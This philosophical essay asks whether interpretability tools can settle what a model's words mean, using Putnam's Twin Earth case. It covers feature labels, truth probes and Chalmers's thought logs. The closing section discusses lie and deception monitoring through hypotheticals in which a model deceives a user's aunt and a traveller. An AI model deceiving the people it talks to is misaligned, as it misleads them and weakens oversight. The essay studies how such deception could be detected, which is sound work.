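A newer tool translates activations directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, automated investigators had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. According to an author's summary of the paper, investigators with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

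### Why the tools give the same report for both models

All these tools are calculations. If a tool receives only a model's weights and activations, its report is a function of them:

report = G(weights, activations)

The Earth model and the Twin Earth model have the same weights and the same activations for any given sentence, so the interpretability tool G returns the same report for both. This is true whatever G is, including tools that nobody has invented yet. If G makes random choices, each possible report has the same probability for both models.

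The argument also applies to near-duplicates. Suppose engineers on each planet train a thousand models on matching files, starting from random weights. The tools would give two thousand different reports, but no one could sort them by planet better than by guessing, because the starting weights come from the same random process on both planets.

This doesn't show that the two models' words have the same content. It only shows where not to look for a difference.

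Some tools also use the training data, but in the base case the two training files are identical, token for token, so a tool that reads them still gives the same report for both models. To tell the models apart, it would need a record of where the text came from. Chalmers includes a neural network's history, along with its weights and activations, among the facts that an interpreter can use. That helps with the twins only if "history" covers the people who wrote the text and their surroundings, as well as the file.

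### Who writes the label "water"?

An autoencoder produces numbers without labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the results of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Someone has to decide that feature 20,417, for example, is the water feature, and the environment affects that decision.

Usually a language model writes the label. In the procedure used in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model reads ten documents in which the feature was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten in which it wasn't. To check a label, a model uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

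The labellers on Earth and Twin Earth read the same sentences about people drawing water from wells, and both write "water". If Putnam is right, the Earth label means that the feature is about H2O and the Twin Earth label means that it is about XYZ. Each labeller may be right about its local model. But if the Earth labeller examined the Twin Earth model, it would write "water" again and wrongly label the feature as being about H2O.

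We could test three more explicit labels that avoid the word "water." The table shows how well each label would predict the feature's activity if the predictor knew which planet each document came from. The results are the same for both models.

| Documents used for the test | "H2O" | "XYZ" | "The clear liquid that fills the lakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | well | badly | well |
| Twin Earth only | badly | well | well |
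| Half from each | about half the cases | about half the cases | well |

The explicit labels "H2O" and "XYZ" get different scores on the test only because of the documents the tester chose. The broad label never scores lower than the others, so a researcher who trusts the scores will prefer it. But the scores are a poor reason to conclude that "water" in the model's output refers to the broad kind. That depends on whether Putnam was right that XYZ isn't water.

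More careful tests of the feature wouldn't show whether it represents H2O or XYZ. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a Golden Gate Bridge feature has to be specific as well as sensitive, since a feature for bridges in general would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers therefore checked that the feature reached its highest activations only for that bridge. We can similarly check that a water feature isn't active for gin, but not that it isn't active for XYZ, because Twin Earth's text about XYZ is the same as Earth's text about H2O.

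*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests feature labels on Serbian, which people write in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. If a feature follows meaning, its label should hold in both. Twin Earth is the opposite case, with the same spelling but a different liquid, so a label could pass the Serbian test and still name the wrong liquid.

Interventions have the same limit. If engineers amplified the water feature in both models, both would bring up "water" in every conversation, in exactly the same words. This would show that the feature causes the models to write about "water", but not which liquid the word refers to.

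The same point holds for the Othello model, which doesn't involve chemistry. Its training text was only lists of squares such as "F5 D6 C3", with no mention of colours. Suppose that people on Twin Earth play by the same rules with red and green tiles. A model trained there on the same lists could have the same weights, and Twin Earth's researchers would train a probe to tell red from green where ours train one to tell black from white. Both probes and both interventions would work, with the colour names supplied by researchers who have seen the boards.

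A natural language autoencoder does its own labelling, using words it learned in a particular environment. Suppose one is trained on Earth and an identical one on Twin Earth, and both describe an activation as "someone is asking for water". On the view that words inherit their reference from the text a model learned from, the two descriptions would be about different liquids, even though the wording is the same.

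### A truth probe and a glass of XYZ

Suppose a traveller on Twin Earth fills a glass from a lake and asks both models what is in it. Both write "The liquid in this glass is water". A truth probe applied to the last token's activations gives a score of 0.82 for both models. If a model's training history determines what its words refer to, the Earth model's sentence is false and the Twin Earth model's is true.

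Lowering the score wouldn't help, because the probe must give the same result for both models, which will be right for one and wrong for the other.

We might hope to train the probe better by showing it glasses from both planets. Imagine 100 recordings of the Earth model writing the sentence after the same prompt, 50 of them about glasses of H2O and 50 about glasses of XYZ. The engineers label the H2O cases true and the XYZ cases false. The activations are the same in all 100 recordings, so the probe has to give every one the same score p. Its average penalty is

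−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.5, so the best the probe can learn is that it doesn't know.

Ordinary probes can also fail for a reason that is easier to fix. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained only on cases where a model followed its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribed. The truth may still be recoverable from the activations, so more varied examples could help. They wouldn't help in the Twin Earth case, because the activations don't contain the difference in meaning.

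*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a model trained only on text could come to encode truth in a form that a probe can track. In the paper's simple setting, true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text predicts the next statement better. The small model trained in this setting first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. Larger pretrained models showed a similar pattern.

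This explains why the probe would work on both planets, as long as each model is used on the planet where it was trained. Reliable authors on Earth write truths about H2O, and reliable authors on Twin Earth write truths about XYZ in the same words, so "the lake is full of water" belongs with the true statements in both corpora.

Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a method of asking a model whether a statement is correct, with A for correct and B for incorrect. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the statement's score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The two models would give the same probabilities, so the score would be the same for both.

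### Chalmers's three answers

Chalmers wants interpretability to report more than features. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. He therefore proposes a thought log, which would list a system's goals and judgements over time. In his example, a chess program's log might include the goal of winning and the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. To avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds, he also counts states like a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

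The log for either of our models might contain the entry "Judgement: the liquid in this glass is water". Chalmers raises Twin Earth as an objection to his own project, because the content of such a judgement may depend on the system's environment, and he offers three answers.

One option is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the model. Chalmers admits that it may not be obvious in advance which facts to include, and that some may be unknown. The pairs of models with matching weights in earlier sections show how varied these facts could be.

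| Models with the same weights | What the interpreter would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Earth model and Twin Earth model | What filled the lakes where the authors lived |
| Northern and southern models | How local doctors use "arthritis" |
| Models fine-tuned on the hoax and genuine leaflets | Who printed the leaflets |
| Earth model and swamp model | Whether anyone trained the model |

No checklist would cover every such case. But an interpreter who belongs to the authors' community can often get the content right without knowing these facts. An Earth interpreter in 1750 who knew no chemistry and wrote "the model judges that this is water" would have attributed a judgement about H2O to the Earth model, because the interpreter's own word "water" already referred to H2O. The interpreter needs these facts when they and the authors come from different places.

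His second answer is to log only narrow content, which both models share. He thinks this may be enough for many interpretability purposes. But narrow content is hard to write down in words that don't themselves have wide content.

The third answer combines the first two. The interpreter uses environmental facts when they are available and otherwise writes a description that is narrower than the word, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". Chalmers thinks this usually loses little explanatory power. For a model, "here" can mean the place where the people who wrote its training text lived. This answer is the most practical of the three because it lets the interpreter be as specific as the evidence allows.

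### Does interpretability assume internalism?

Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability research wrongly assumes internalism, because it looks for the meaning of a system's states in the system's internal structure. They use a case with water and another clear liquid to argue that the meaning isn't there. They would reject Chalmers's second answer, although his first supports most of their view.

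The charge is fair to a researcher who thinks that the label "water" describes something found entirely inside the model, but less fair to the whole field, because much of the work doesn't try to determine content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, which is what it represents. Finding the pattern that a model uses whenever it deals with "water" is a discovery about a vehicle, and it holds whether or not externalism is true.

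Researchers also rely on the outside world more than the charge suggests. They use what they know about the documents to label a feature, and they use what they know about which cities are in France to train a truth probe. Their practice is therefore closer to externalism than it looks, but they rarely say which parts of a result come from the model and which from their own knowledge.

According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a representation must carry information, the system must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent. In the Twin Earth glass example, the Earth model misrepresents the contents of the glass and the Twin Earth model doesn't, although their activations match, so misrepresentation can't depend on activations alone.

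Even the environment may not be enough to determine what belongs in a thought log. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* revives a worry from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything an agent does equally well. If so, a thought log would reflect choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either find constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation or give up the idea that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour.

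The twins illustrate part of the worry. A log could use "H2O", "XYZ" or "clear liquid" throughout and fit what either model writes. The facts about the lakes rule out "XYZ" for the Earth model, but they don't decide between "H2O" and "clear liquid". That depends on whether "water" applies to things because of their underlying make-up or their appearance, which people disagree about. To be accurate, a log for the Earth model might therefore have to leave the choice open or include the view of kind words it relies on.

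### Which content matters for which job?

Narrow content is enough to predict what either model will write. Chalmers concedes that the model's algorithm will often allow better predictions, but he defends thought logs because people can understand them and because they give reasons and reveal general patterns. For example, one fact about how a model treats "water" explains its advice on plants, fires and thirst.

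Whether wide content explains behaviour depends partly on what we count as behaviour. If behaviour is the string of words a model produces, the twins behave alike, and wide content has no difference to explain. But we could also describe the Earth model as telling someone that H2O puts out fires. The Twin Earth model never does that, so on this description the twins behave differently. The same choice arises for people, since Oscar and Twin Oscar make the same arm movements but only Oscar reaches for H2O.

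An internalist will say that the second description just adds the surroundings to the first. That is hard to refute when we consider only a single sentence. Wide content is more useful for explaining why a model's advice succeeds or fails. Suppose that XYZ, unlike H2O, eats through aluminium, a metal that nobody had isolated in 1780. A cook on Twin Earth asks the Earth model whether water harms cooking pots, reads that it doesn't, and ruins an aluminium pan. We can explain the model's answer without mentioning either liquid. To explain why advice that had always worked on Earth failed here, we need to know that the people who wrote it had learned it from H2O. The internalist could still call this a fact about those people and not part of what the model's words mean. So wide content is a convenient way to explain success and failure, but perhaps not a necessary one.

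To tell whether "The liquid in this glass is water" is true, we need to know what "water" refers to and what is in the glass. A truth probe may help find sentences that don't fit with the rest of what a model learned, but someone still has to check those sentences against the world.

Detecting lies, by contrast, mainly involves comparing a model with itself. Suppose a user writes, "I have poured a glass of gin. Please tell my aunt what is in it, but remember that she disapproves of gin." The model tells the aunt, "There is water in this glass." The user doesn't know that someone filled the gin bottle with tap water. The table compares this case with one where the user simply says that the glass holds water.

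| What the user told the model | What is in the glass | Earth model's sentence | Twin Earth model's sentence | Does it match what the model was told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | H2O | true | false | yes |
| Water | XYZ | false | true | yes |
| Gin | H2O | true | false | no |
| Gin | XYZ | false | true | no |

The last column is the same for both models, so a tool that reads only their internals could in principle fill it in. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually take lying to involve a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe. On that definition, only the Twin Earth model lies in the third row and only the Earth model lies in the fourth. Anyone monitoring a model for dishonesty would want to catch both models in both rows, so they would do better to look for statements that a model doesn't treat as true.

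This assumes that the model has something like beliefs. Williams and colleagues describe an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce suitable behaviour. Researchers can test this by intervening on the state, and the result would again be the same for both models.

Deception means intentionally giving someone a false belief, which doesn't always require a lie. For example, the Earth model could be running on Twin Earth and have learned from its prompt that people there use "water" for XYZ. To stop a thirsty traveller from drinking a bottle of XYZ, it tells her, "There is no water in this bottle." This is true if the model's word still refers to H2O, and false if the conversation has given the word her meaning. She is deceived either way, so a monitor has to find out that the model expects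 and wants her to think the bottle is empty, but not what the word refers to. Detecting what the model wants is harder than detecting what it expects because, as Chalmers notes, probes work for states that resemble beliefs and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.
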